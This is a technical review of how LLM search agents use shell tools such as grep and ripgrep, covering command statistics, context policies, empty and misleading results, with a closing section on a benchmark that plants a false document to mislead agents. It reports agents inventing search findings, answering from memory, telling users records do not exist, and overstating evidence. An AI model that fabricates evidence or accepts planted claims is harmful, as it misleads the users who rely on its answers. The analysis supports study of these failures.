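An agent can sometimes skip a step in a chain of searches. Salemi and colleagues asked their agent what "highest" distinction an American chemist had received, describing the chemist only as the father of the lead singer of a band called The Joggers. The agent searched for passages with both "The Joggers" and "singer". The first result was about the singer's brother and named their father, George M. Whitesides, so the agent could search for the chemist without first looking up the singer. It correctly answered that Whitesides had the highest Hirsch index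 (a measure based on publications and citations) of any living chemist.

The model may also fill a gap from memory. One of Salemi and colleagues' training examples asks who developed the prototype pacemaker used by the 34th US president. The first search returns a passage that begins mid-sentence with "later the 34th president of the United States". The part printed in the paper does not include his name, but the next command is `rg -F "Eisenhower" corpus.jsonl | rg -i -F "pacemaker" | head -n 5`, which finds the surgeon R Adams Cowley. The name may appear later in the passage, but the model could easily have supplied it from memory.

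Salemi and colleagues' agent ran only slightly more commands per question on the multi-step datasets (2.8 to 3.8 on average) than on the single-step ones (2.3 to 2.7). It averaged 6.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, where it could take up to 16 turns rather than 6.

### Which commands agents run

Li and colleagues sorted 3,168 shell commands that DCI-Agent-Lite ran in 100 cases, or about 32 per case:

| Type of command | Share |
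|---|---|
| Search with a limit on the output (`head`) | 56.2% |
| Search that filters another search | 20.6% |
| Counting or other aggregation (`wc`) | 7.8% |
| Search for a single keyword | 6.3% |
| Listing a folder (`ls`) | 4.3% |
| Python script | 2.4% |
| Filtering a list of file names | 2.1% |
| Printing a whole file (`cat`) | 0.1% |
| Other | 0.2% |

The 0.1% for whole files is about three commands, but it understates how much the agent reads because these figures exclude its separate file-reading tool. In Li and colleagues' tests with similar settings, the agent averaged 35 to 37 tool calls per question on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. If the 3,168 commands come from those runs, the agent also used the file-reading tool about four or five times per question.

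The model seems to have limited its output without being told to. Li and colleagues instruct it to use varied keywords and run several searches at once, but their prompt doesn't mention `head`. Salemi and colleagues, by contrast, tell their agent to "always cap output" and give it a two-stage search to copy. Their agent filters the results of one search with another in 70% of its commands, which partly reflects those instructions and its training examples.

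In Salemi and colleagues' statistics, the structure of the agent's pipelines stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. This does not really support their claim, which they also make, that reinforcement learning moved the agent towards pipelines with more stages. The agent did run fewer commands per question (2.56, down from 3.06) and used `head` to keep about ten lines instead of five.

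The Claude Code version of DCI made 62.4% of its tool calls through the shell and 33.0% through the separate Grep tool. Its shell commands break down as follows:

| Purpose of the shell command | Share |
|---|---|
| Chained search | 22.3% |
| Looking at the text around a match | 18.0% |
| Matching a regular expression | 17.0% |
| Locating files | 14.0% |
| Reading a whole document | 9.1% |
| Five other purposes together | 19.6% |

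Li and colleagues classified these commands by purpose rather than by form, so the two tables are not directly comparable. The tables still suggest that Claude Code was more likely to print a whole file through the shell, as it did with the football articles.

Coding agents open files much more often. Drenova analysed 202,142 tool calls from 1,983 recorded sessions in the repository of Entire's own command-line program, and classed 48.8% of them as related to search:

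| Search-related tool call | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or retrieving a file | 48,322 | 49.0% |
| Searching through the shell | 23,180 | 23.5% |
| Separate grep tool | 23,136 | 23.5% |
| Other | 3,917 | 4.0% |

Entire builds search tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that search is a large part of their work. The total also counts every file read as search, although agents often open a file to edit it. Shell searches and the grep tool together make up 23% of all tool calls, which is still a large share, but the figure comes from a single repository.

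### Cutting, clearing and summarizing output

A long search can produce more text than the model can use. Li and colleagues tested three ways of dealing with this in DCI-Agent-Lite:

- **Truncation** cuts each output to a maximum length before the model sees it.
- **Compaction** clears old outputs once they add up to more than 240,000 characters, and leaves a short placeholder for each. It keeps the 12 most recent turns intact.
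- **Summarization** takes over if the text is still too long after compaction. A model writes a summary to replace the older history, and the harness keeps the latest 20,000 tokens as they are.

Compaction removes the output but keeps a record of the tool call, so the agent can repeat a search if it needs the result again. Some harnesses avoid part of the problem by saving long outputs to files. On the Wikipedia questions, Salemi and colleagues instead limit their agent to 6 turns with up to 2,048 tokens of output each. The total is at most 12,288 tokens, which fits in the 16,384-token window, so the harness never has to clear anything.

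Li and colleagues compared five policies on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. "Evidence kept" is the share of gold documents still in the model's context at the end:

| Policy | Tool calls | Cost per question | Evidence kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 28.5 | $0.072 | 26.9% | 72% |
| Truncation at 50,000 characters | 29.0 | $0.072 | 31.3% | 75% |
| Truncation at 20,000 characters | 30.0 | $0.059 | 27.2% | 69% |
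| 20,000 characters and compaction | 36.9 | $0.111 | 27.0% | 77% |
| 20,000 characters, compaction and summarization | 35.4 | $0.102 | 28.0% | 73% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is a "sweet spot" at which an agent forgets selectively. With 100 questions, a score of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. If five equally good systems each answered a different random set of 100 questions, the best and worst would differ by about 10 points on average, which is more than the 8-point difference here.

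The policies were apparently tested on the same questions, which removes some of the noise. But the gap between 69% and 77% would be significant at the 5% level only if at most twelve questions had different outcomes under the two policies, with ten in favour of compaction and two against. Li and colleagues do not report how many did. An agent can easily succeed on a question in one run and fail on it in the next, so more than twelve would not be surprising.

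The sample also seems easier than the full benchmark. DCI-Agent-Lite with compaction scored 77% on these 100 questions but 62.9% on the full set, a gap of about three standard errors. The scores in the table are therefore useful mainly for comparing the policies with one another.

Clearing old outputs makes room for more searches, which helps explain why the agent with compaction made 29% more tool calls than the agent with no context management. It also cost 55% more to run.

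A larger test found the opposite effect on cost. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran SWE-agent on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. They either kept the full history, replaced all but the last ten outputs with placeholders, or had a model summarize older turns. In most configurations, placeholders and summaries each cut the cost by about half compared with the full history. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, for example, placeholders reduced the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, and the agent solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 53.4% with the full history.

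Neither placeholders nor summaries significantly changed the solve rate in four of the five configurations. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget, which fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders and to 31.4% with summaries. Even with 500 tasks, each score had a 95% margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. The results suggest an agent can usually do without its older outputs, and a summary is seldom worth the extra work. However, the tasks involved fixing bugs, and an agent that has to combine clues from many documents may benefit more from keeping what it read early on.

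### How much the full shell adds

Li and colleagues also tested how much DCI-Agent-Lite needs the shell. They gave one version only grep and a tool for reading files, and the other the full shell:

| Tools | Tool calls | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grep and file reader | 19 | $0.036 | 61% |
| Full shell | 35 | $0.102 | 73% |

An agent with the same model and the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever scored 45%, so most of the advantage over that agent did not require pipelines, counting or scripts.

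The shell's 12-point gain is better supported than the gaps between the context policies, but it is still uncertain. If the two versions had answered separate samples of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 25 points. If they had answered the same questions, the gain would be significant as long as they disagreed on no more than thirty. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because the agent with the shell could chain filters and test whole files, but it also made nearly twice as many tool calls and cost almost three times as much. A version with only grep and a file reader might do as well if it searched for longer.

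More tools did not always help earlier models. Yang and colleagues tested SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, and it solved seven more of the 300 tasks with its special search commands than with ordinary shell search, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved eighteen more than with the tool that showed one match at a time, which is less likely to be chance.

The amount of text the agent saw also seemed to affect its score. SWE-agent scored 18.0% with a file viewer that showed 100 lines, 14.3% when Yang and colleagues cut the viewer to 30 lines, and 12.7% when they showed the whole file. SWE-agent normally kept only the last five outputs in full, and it scored 15.0% when it kept all of them. These tests used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, so the ideal number of lines has probably changed.

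## When a search returns nothing

An empty result shows only that a command printed no matching lines. The text may not be in the collection, but the agent may also have used the wrong word, searched the wrong folder or run a command that failed. A retriever rarely returns an empty result, because it returns its top-k passages even when nothing in the index answers the question (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026, *Search Engines Never Say No*). grep gives a clearer signal, but the agent has to work out what caused it.

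### Possible causes

Most of the checks in this table use options from Debian's *RG(1)*, the manual page for ripgrep.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The text uses another word | The pattern is `goitre` and the file has "goiter" | Search for a stem or a synonym |
| The words are not side by side | The pattern is `water bottle` and the file has "a bottle of water" | Search for each word separately |
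| A line break splits the phrase | One line ends in "water" and the next begins with "bottle" | `rg -U 'water\s+bottle' .` |
| A special character changes the pattern | The pattern contains `$` or a bracket | Use `-F` and single quotes |
| The agent chose the wrong folder | The documents are one level up | `rg --files folder` lists the files ripgrep would search |
| ripgrep skipped the file | The file is hidden | Search again with `-uuu -L`, or use `--debug` to see the reason |
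| The command ran out of time | The collection is one very large file | Search a small part of it, or add `--stats`, which prints a summary when a search finishes |
| The command hid an error | It ends in `2>/dev/null` | Run it again without that ending and without a pipeline |
| The harness cut the output | One matching line is extremely long | Count the matching lines with `wc -l` |
| The text is not there | | Rule out the other causes |

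Special characters can make a search fail at two points, because the shell processes the command before ripgrep does. In `rg "US$500" .`, the shell replaces `$5` with the value of a variable, which is normally empty, so ripgrep searches for "US00". Single quotes prevent this, but `$` also marks the end of a line in a regular expression, so the pattern still can't match. `rg -F 'US$500' .` works. In grep, unlike ripgrep, "or" is written `\|` unless the command includes the `-E` option, so `grep "goitre|goiter"` searches for a literal vertical bar and usually finds nothing.

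By default, ripgrep skips hidden files, binary files, symbolic links (pointers to files stored elsewhere) and anything that matches an ignore rule, such as those in a project's `.gitignore` file. Programmers often list data folders in `.gitignore` to keep them out of version control, so a search from the top of a project can miss every file in those folders. The option `-uuu` turns off all these filters except the one for symbolic links, which `-L` turns off. Naming a file in the command also overrides the ignore rules.

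These options don't help with most PDFs, which usually store their text in compressed form. ripgrep can run a converter on them first with `--pre`. It can also read gzip and other compressed files with `-z`, but if the decompression program is missing, it prints no error message by default.

ripgrep may also search the wrong input. If a command names no folder and the harness has left the standard input open, ripgrep may read that input and ignore the files. The manual recommends naming the folder explicitly, as in `rg foo ./`. A file filter can go wrong in a similar way. `-g foo` does not limit the search to the folder `foo`, because the files inside it do not match that name. The correct form is `-g 'foo/**'`.

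Searches for missing text are especially likely to time out, because grep has to read every file to the end. With the option `-m 3`, grep can stop reading a file after three matching lines. Claude Code used this option in the Don Quixote example when it searched for `Rocinante` again.

The harness can make a successful search look empty. In the *Made You Up* trajectory, the search for "tank" returned "(no output)", followed by a note about a 50 KB limit and the name of a log file containing the full output. The first matching line was probably longer than the limit, so the harness dropped it. A model that read only the first part of this message would conclude that no document mentions a tank.

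### Exit codes and hidden errors

Every command returns a number, its exit code, when it finishes. According to GNU, grep normally returns 0 if it selected a line, 1 if it did not and 2 if an error occurred. ripgrep uses the same codes. It returns 2 if the pattern is faulty, or if it can't read one of the files, even if it finds matches in others. With the `-q` option, which suppresses output, both programs return 0 if they find a match, even if an error occurs.

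An exit code of 1 means that the search finished without an error and found no match. But ripgrep may still have skipped hidden or ignored files, because it does not treat skipping them as an error.

Pipelines often hide these exit codes. A pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command, according to the *Pipelines* page of GNU's Bash manual, and `head` returns 0 even if it receives no lines. More than half of the shell commands that DCI-Agent-Lite ran were searches piped into `head`, so their exit codes would not have distinguished a match from a failure.

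Bash has an option called `pipefail` that makes a pipeline return the last code other than 0. This helps with `head`, but not when a second search follows the first:

| Command | First search finds a match | First search finds nothing | First search fails with no output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rg` alone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `rg`, then `head` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `rg`, then `head`, with `pipefail` | 0 | 1 | 2 |
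| `rg`, then another `rg` | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `rg`, then another `rg`, with `pipefail` | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, a failed first search passes no lines to the second. The second search then returns exit code 1, the same code as an ordinary search with no match. To find the error, the agent has to run the first search separately or print Bash's `PIPESTATUS` variable, which records the exit code of every command in the pipeline.

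Error messages can disappear too. Commands print them on a separate stream, and an ordinary pipe passes on only the normal output. An agent can discard the error stream with `2>/dev/null` or close it with `2>&-`, as Claude Code does in several of the published trajectories. grep's `-s` option is more selective and, according to Debian's manual page, suppresses messages about missing or unreadable files. ripgrep's `--no-messages` is similar and still reports a faulty pattern.

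Hiding error messages does not change the exit code, so an agent that runs a single command can still see that something went wrong. Ending the command in `2>&- | head` hides both the messages and the search's exit code. Bash can send errors through the pipe with `|&`, but if the next command is another search, that search will usually filter them out.

### What to try next

A sensible order is to test the command first, then the pattern, and only then the assumption that the text is there:

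1. Run the same command on a string that must be present, such as a phrase from a file that the agent has already opened. If this also returns nothing, the fault is in the command or the choice of files, and synonyms won't help.
2. Shorten the pattern. Every line that contains `water bottle scuffle` also contains `water bottle`, so a shorter string can only add matches.
3. Try synonyms and other forms of the word. `rg -o -i -I 'squirt\w*' . | sort | uniq -c` lists the forms that occur in the files and counts them, which is more reliable than guessing.
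4. List the folders and file names. They may show how the collection is organised or use a better search term.
5. Search for another clue. A name or date from a different part of the question may lead to the same document.
6. Stop and report what the search covered. An agent can say that it found no mention of an incident in these files under these words. It should not say that the incident never happened.

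A successful test on "football" shows that the folder and most of the options are right, but it does not test the special characters in the original pattern or show that ripgrep searched every file.

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) contains a rule for failed searches that covers some of the same steps. It requires the agent to try synonyms, split up a multi-step question or broaden the query, and it forbids a final answer until the agent has read at least one relevant source. The rule omits a check that the search itself works. That check matters more with shell commands because there are more ways to get them wrong.

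Some evidence suggests that small changes to a query are not enough. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) examines agents that search document collections with BM25. After a failed first search, larger changes to the query correlated with higher accuracy. The changes may not have caused the higher accuracy, because stronger models may be better both at changing their queries and at answering questions.

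### The water-bottle case

In one of the failed runs that Li and colleagues published, the agent had to name the opponent in a European football match from clues about a player who was on the bench. The player was on loan from the club he was on the bench for. While on loan, he played in a 2019 match in England where a scuffle started when a home player squirted him with a water bottle. The away team finished that match with six shots on goal, four yellow cards and four corners. The correct answer is FC Krasnodar.

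Claude Code's first two searches, for the literal strings `water bottle squirt` and `water bottle scuffle 2019`, return nothing. The obvious next step is to search the whole collection for `water bottle` or `squirt` alone. None of the published turns includes such a search, but the paper omits most of the 92 turns.

By turn 12, the model is trying to recall such an incident and mentions Brentford, Leeds and Millwall, among other clubs. It then opens an article on Arsenal's loan signings and finds Denis Suárez, who came from Barcelona in the 2018–19 season. The printed part of the article does not mention a water bottle. At turn 55, the model writes that André Gomes, on loan from Barcelona to Everton, "fits much better", but by turn 68 it has returned to Suárez.

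The model finds that Suárez's loan began on 31 January 2019, so he could have been on Barcelona's bench in the Champions League the previous autumn. Barcelona's group-stage opponents were PSV Eindhoven, Tottenham and Inter Milan. The model finds nothing to show whether he attended any of these matches.

At turn 70, the model writes that it should stop speculating and search for the incident directly. Its next commands instead search for Suárez's name and look through a Swansea City page about former players, where the first result is a striker from the 1970s. At turn 89, it writes that it is running low on budget and has found no evidence of the water-bottle incident. It names several more possible players, including Martin Ødegaard and Shinji Kagawa, and then searches for "scuffle" and "altercation".

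The last published search includes the pattern `UCL.*2018`, where UCL stands for the UEFA Champions League. The results include pages from an astronomy journal, probably because the search ignores case and "ucl" also occurs in "nuclear". The agent then answers Inter Milan.

Li and colleagues say that the agent correctly identified Suárez and Barcelona and got only the opponent wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the correct answer, because Krasnodar is not among the three opponents the model lists. The agent probably had the wrong player. Without evidence of the incident, it could not check any candidate against the question's most distinctive clue.

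The evidence was probably in the collection, because annotators had checked this for every BrowseComp-Plus question. The two empty results therefore most likely came from poor search patterns.

Some later searches may also have missed files. Several of them pass file names through `xargs`, which normally treats an apostrophe as a quotation mark, so it can look for a file under the wrong name or stop with an error. The collection contains at least one file name with an apostrophe, because another trajectory lists a file whose name begins with "Don't". The searches also close the error stream with `2>&-`, so the agent would not have seen an error message. The published output does not show whether the apostrophe affected the search.

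The prompt instructed the agent to give a confidence score below 50% if the evidence was weak or missing. The printed answer has no score and begins with "Based on all available corpus evidence", although the model had just written that it could not find which match Suárez had attended.

### Stopping, guessing and inventing

Chandradevan and colleagues tested what models do when a search tool tells them it has found nothing. They used a BM25 index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed the passages that would answer each question. In some runs, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. In others, it returned an empty list or a short message. The table shows how often four of the models declined to answer on 257 questions from Natural Questions:

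| Model | Irrelevant passages | Empty list | Message that no reliable results were found | Message with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 85.6% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 25.3% | 34.2% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The empty list is the closest equivalent to grep printing nothing. It made Qwen3-8B decline most questions but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Search-R1, a model trained to answer questions with a search tool.

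Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 often answered from memory. When the tool reported no reliable results, they still answered an average of 39% of questions correctly across Natural Questions and a second dataset, HotpotQA. Even a correct answer from memory can mislead someone who wants to know what the files contain. The models also gave many wrong answers. Telling them in the system prompt to answer "unknown" if the results contained no evidence worked better than the tool's message. They declined 17.3% of questions with this instruction, compared with 3.2% with the message.

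Search-R1 searched more often after the message, but it also invented results. In 72% of its wrong answers under this condition, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one case, after four searches returned nothing, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". This is true of *Hamlet*, but it did not come from the searches.

A harness for shell search could add similar advice to an empty result, but this might make some models give up too soon. In this experiment, the message appeared only when the answer was missing, whereas an empty result from grep often means that the pattern was bad. When the message included the advice, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.00 searches per question from Natural Questions, so it almost always stopped after the first one. Stopping then was right in the experiment, but with grep it would prevent the agent from correcting a bad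 pattern.

Some models give up early without such advice. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports that refusals were GPT-4.1 Nano's most common failure, at 48.2%, and attributes them to abandoning the search too soon. Other agents repeat the same search, as the coding agent in the Django example did when it searched for `oauth2` six times.

Small models are especially prone to guessing. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) found that small Qwen3 models searched less often than larger ones, although they store less knowledge. Even after training on successful trajectories from the 32-billion-parameter model, the 1.7-billion-parameter model made only 1.89 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for the larger model. This was partly because the large model sometimes answered from memory in the training examples, and the small one learned to do the same without having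 the knowledge.

The researchers then kept only trajectories in which the large model consistently searched for its information, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy. On HotpotQA, it raised the small model's F1 score from 47.9 to 57.6, close to the large model's 60.3. It did not help on the hardest questions, those in BrowseComp-Plus, where the small model scored 10.1 with ordinary training and 10.0 with the policy.

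Liu and colleagues also replaced 10% of the search results with failed retrievals. Scores fell by 12.1 points for the untrained and ordinarily trained small models, but by only 2.3 and 1.7 points for two models trained to always search. In a further test, models could answer from memory the 5% of search queries they were most confident about. On HotpotQA, the score of the small model trained on the filtered trajectories fell by 4.8 points and that of the large model by 0.3. These agents used a retriever, but agents that use grep run a similar risk of guessing after a failed search.

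### How often agents recover

No one seems to have published a recovery rate for shell search, meaning the share of empty searches after which an agent goes on to find the evidence. Li and colleagues classify their agents' commands but do not count what happened after an empty result. The closest measurements come from other kinds of search, and they vary widely.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on commercial data services that can return zero rows without an error when they don't recognise a search term. For example, one service files people who work in information security under "it". Models tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", and got zero results each time. Of 94 runs that ended with zero rows, only 11 included a second attempt with a different term, and none of those recovered.

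In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In 12%, it invented a figure. After the service returned nothing, one model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. The researchers have ties to the company whose platform they used. None of the 11 recovery attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true recovery rate could be as high as 28%.

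*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) reports a much better result for graph databases, which store records and the links between them. When a model's database query fails or returns nothing, an agent with access to the database tries to repair it. The agent recovered 91.7% of these queries on average across models, but a recovered query can still return the wrong answer. For Gemini Flash, the results of recovered queries had an average similarity score of only 0.44 when compared with the correct results.

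The main difference is probably that the repair agent could look up the vocabulary in the database, while the models in *SilentProbe* had to guess which terms the service accepted. An agent with a shell can also find these terms by listing files, reading examples and counting the words in them. It therefore has a better chance of recovering than the models in *SilentProbe*, provided it inspects the files before trying another synonym.

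## When a search returns the wrong thing

A match shows only that a string occurs in a file. The matching line may be about a different person, use the word in another sense or describe something that has since changed, and grep prints it the same way it prints the line the agent needs. Wrong matches are harder to notice than an empty result because the agent can still write an answer from them.

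### Similar names

Exact matching separates similar names when the question contains a string that only one of them has. Salemi and colleagues asked their trained agent which major city Faith Lutheran Middle School and High School is near. It searched for the school's name and correctly answered Las Vegas, although the output began with a biography of a retired football player. An agent with an embedding retriever searched three times and got Faith Lutheran High School in Crystal Lake, Illinois, each time. It added "Illinois" to its second query and "Chicago" to its third, which steered the search further towards the wrong school, and it answered Chicago.

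A full name can still lead to the wrong article. When the grep agent searched for the actor Paul DeBoy, the first passage was about his cousin PJ DeBoy, whose article mentions him. The agent still found Paul's role in *Red Dead Redemption* and correctly named Rockstar San Diego as the game's developer. If two people have the same name, searching for the name alone cannot separate them, so the agent has to add a birth year, an occupation or a place.

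Salemi and colleagues count the Rockstar question as a success for exact matching because the embedding agent answered with the parent company, Rockstar Games. But that agent had noted in its reasoning that Rockstar San Diego developed the game and Rockstar Games published it. It had the right evidence and chose the better-known name, so a different search tool might not have helped. The paper prints eight such comparisons, six of them successes for grep, but these examples don't show how often each outcome occurs.

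### Words with several uses

A pipeline can require two words to appear in the same passage, but it can't check how they are related. For the question about the "highest" distinction of the chemist George M. Whitesides, the agent searched for passages about him that contain "highest". The first result was about the biotechnology company Genzyme, which had won the National Medal of Technology, described as the highest honour of its kind. The agent had already read the correct answer, Whitesides's Hirsch index, but had treated it as a possible distractor because it was looking for an award. It returned to that answer only after the second search.

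A search of source code can return lines that contain the right name but don't affect the running program. For example, an agent might search for `max_retries` to find out how many times a payment program retries a failed request. The output might include a test that sets the value to 1, a comment that it used to be 5, and the live code that reads the value from a settings file. Only the live code affects the running program. Adding `-g '!tests/**'` to a ripgrep command leaves out the test folder. The agent also has to check that something calls the function it has found, to rule out dead code.

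*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* proposes making the connections between functions visible to grep. Its CodeAnchor system adds short comments to source files that list which functions call each other and where to look next. In an earlier pilot with 20 tasks, the researchers gave agents a separate tool for exploring the calls, but the agents mostly kept using grep. Comments put the information in files the agents already search, but someone has to regenerate them when the code changes, or they become misleading matches too.

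### Matches hidden behind the cap

A weak match does more damage when it takes up space that a better one needed. This happened when Salemi and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded:

1. The agent ran `rg -F "Citibank" corpus.jsonl | rg -i -F "founded" | head -n 8`, which keeps passages with both words and prints the first eight.
2. The output began with a passage about Relativity Media, a film company founded in 2004. "Founded" referred to the film company, and the passage presumably mentioned Citibank for some other reason.
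3. The bank's own article also contains both words, because it gives 1812 as the year in which Citibank was founded. It must have matched, but apparently came too late in the file to be among the first eight.
4. The agent correctly suspected that the right passage was further down. It did not raise the limit, however. It recalled an 1863 bank charter and searched for "Citibank" together with "1863".
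5. This returned a passage about the banker George Fisher Baker and the First National Bank of the City of New York, a forerunner of Citibank chartered in 1863. The agent answered Abraham Lincoln. The correct answer is James Madison.

The embedding agent found the bank's article with its first query, "when was Citibank founded".

If the right passage is equally likely to be anywhere among N matches, the chance that `head -n k` shows it is k/N. With 200 matches and a limit of eight, that is 4%. If there were three good passages, each placed independently, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 12%. But passages from one article usually sit next to each other in a collection like this, so the output tends to include all of them or none.

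When there are many files, the order is less predictable. ripgrep searches several files at once and, as *A New Role for Relevance* explains, prints matches in the order its threads finish. The same command can therefore put different lines in the first eight on different runs. The option `-j1` makes ripgrep use a single thread, and `--sort path` sorts the files by path. Both make the output more predictable, but neither makes the first matches more likely to be relevant. For that, the harness has to rank the files or the matches.

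An agent can see whether the cap matters by replacing `head -n 8` with `wc -l`. If there are twelve matches, it can read them all. If there are several hundred, it can use a more specific pattern, such as `Citibank was founded`, or print less of each match:

`rg -F "Citibank" corpus.jsonl | rg -i -o '.{0,60}founded.{0,60}' | head -n 50`

This shows up to 60 characters on each side of "founded". Fifty of these snippets take about as much room as ten full passages, and most would show who or what was founded. Long lines can also leave less room for other matches when a harness limits the number of characters, so *A New Role for Relevance* cuts each match to 1,000 characters in its BrowseComp-Plus tests.

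### Old versions and duplicates

A passage can match every word of the question and still be out of date. When asked about the tallest self-supporting tower, the embedding agent found a passage saying that Guinness World Records had called the CN Tower the world's tallest, and answered 1976. The grep agent's output mentioned both the CN Tower and the Tokyo Skytree, so the agent could compare them. It couldn't have done so if the lines about the Skytree had come after the cut-off.

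Old copies of a document are a more direct source of conflict. *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes a system for managing the documents that agents read, describes a test with archived versions of six company documents. Each contradicts the current version on five facts, such as a numerical threshold or the name of a tool. The version history is in a folder called `.versions`. The leading full stop makes the folder hidden, so ripgrep searches it only with an option such as `-uuu`.

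To decide between two versions, the agent should look for a date in the text or in the version history. In a project that uses Git, `git log -1 -- filename` shows the last recorded change to a file. The operating system's date for the file is less reliable because copying or downloading a folder can reset it.

Duplicates can make weak evidence look strong. Five copies of a press release in five files are still one source. `rg -I "pattern" . | sort -u` omits file names and prints each distinct matching line once, but it does not catch lightly reworded copies.

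### Settling on the wrong candidate

The Citibank agent supplied the date 1863 itself and then found a passage that seemed to support it. Agents often do this over a whole search, choosing a plausible candidate early and spending the remaining steps on it. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a web-search benchmark set in Korea, calls this "candidate capture". In one of its examples, the agent names a song from the soundtrack of the wrong television drama.

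When there are many candidates, one that fits a few clues is usually wrong. Suppose there are 4,000 possible footballers and each clue fits 10% of the wrong ones, independently of the other clues. Two clues leave about 40 wrong players alongside the right one, and four leave an average of 0.4. In Li and colleagues' water-bottle case, Denis Suárez fit the clues about the loan and the year, but Claude Code never found anything connecting him to the scuffle.

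grep makes this mistake easy to repeat. Once the candidate's name is in the pattern, every line that comes back mentions the candidate, so the search can't reveal a rival. A better test uses the most distinctive clue and leaves the name out. Agents seldom widen a search in this way. According to *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, broadening was the rarest way for agents to change a query, at under 11% of changes.

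Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured how agents move between candidates in web search. Their first measure is the share of queries that investigate a specific candidate and not just a general clue. The other is the switch rate,

(T − 1) / N,

where N is the number of queries and T is the number of unbroken stretches spent on one direction. An agent that makes twelve queries, four on each of three candidates in turn, has a switch rate of 2/12, or about 17%.

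On BrowseComp, agents succeeded only 25% of the time when they looked into specific candidates but seldom switched, and 26% when they switched often but had no specific candidates. The most successful runs had specific candidates and switched often. This is a correlation, and question difficulty probably affects both the search and the result.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy called HypoSearch. A model proposes up to five hypotheses, a separate search collects evidence for and against each, and a final step compares the evidence. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on a small BrowseComp subset from 46.7% to 60.0%, but running five ordinary searches and keeping the answer with the highest stated confidence scored 58.3%. The published scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the difference a single question. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching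 more than once. The clearer advantage of HypoSearch is that it made about 29% to 35% fewer tool calls than a majority vote over five searches with the two models for which the paper gives figures.

A larger study, *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents often mishandle what they have found. It classified 1,243 failed web searches by eight open-weight models. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers, including settling on one too early and not comparing it with others. In another 19.1%, the agent accepted a candidate that broke an explicit condition in the question. Only 22.8% failed because the agent never looked in the right place. A single annotator labelled each case, so the exact shares are uncertain.

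After the decisive mistake, the agents made 16.7 more tool calls on average. Liang and colleagues tried to rescue 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6:

| What the agent received | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| A fresh start | 20 (9.4%) |
| A general hint to reconsider, at the point of the mistake | 12 (5.6%) |
| Specific advice based on a diagnosis of the mistake | 37 (17.4%) |

A general reminder to think again was no better than starting over, perhaps because the agent still had the misleading history in its context. Specific advice worked better, but the model that wrote it could use the fact that the run had failed. An agent in normal use lacks this information, so it has to check every condition in the question before it answers. It can note which passage supports each condition and treat any condition without a supporting passage as unproven.

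### Planting a false document

*DRNoise* (2026) tests whether an agent notices when a document contradicts the rest of the evidence. Its 100 tasks use business records written for the test and mixed into the BrowseComp-Plus collection. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. This requires combining a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer, Brindle Components, but no single record states it.

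In the second condition, the researchers add one short trade-magazine review that says another company, Orison Fabrication, met both requirements. They change nothing else. The agents search with an embedding retriever.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
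| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Even with the false document present, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task. But it averaged only 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45. It often stopped once it had a direct answer. In at least two cases, however, an agent gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved a record that refuted it.

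The paper includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to refute the false claim, and at each step there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the claim. The chance that it gives the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step it reaches, the chance that it stops at some point in five steps is 67%. A larger search budget does not help after the agent has stopped.

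Several changes to the set-up affected how often GPT-5.4 answered correctly with the false claim present:

| Change | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (a single run) | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 |
| Warning to check summaries against the underlying records | 67 |
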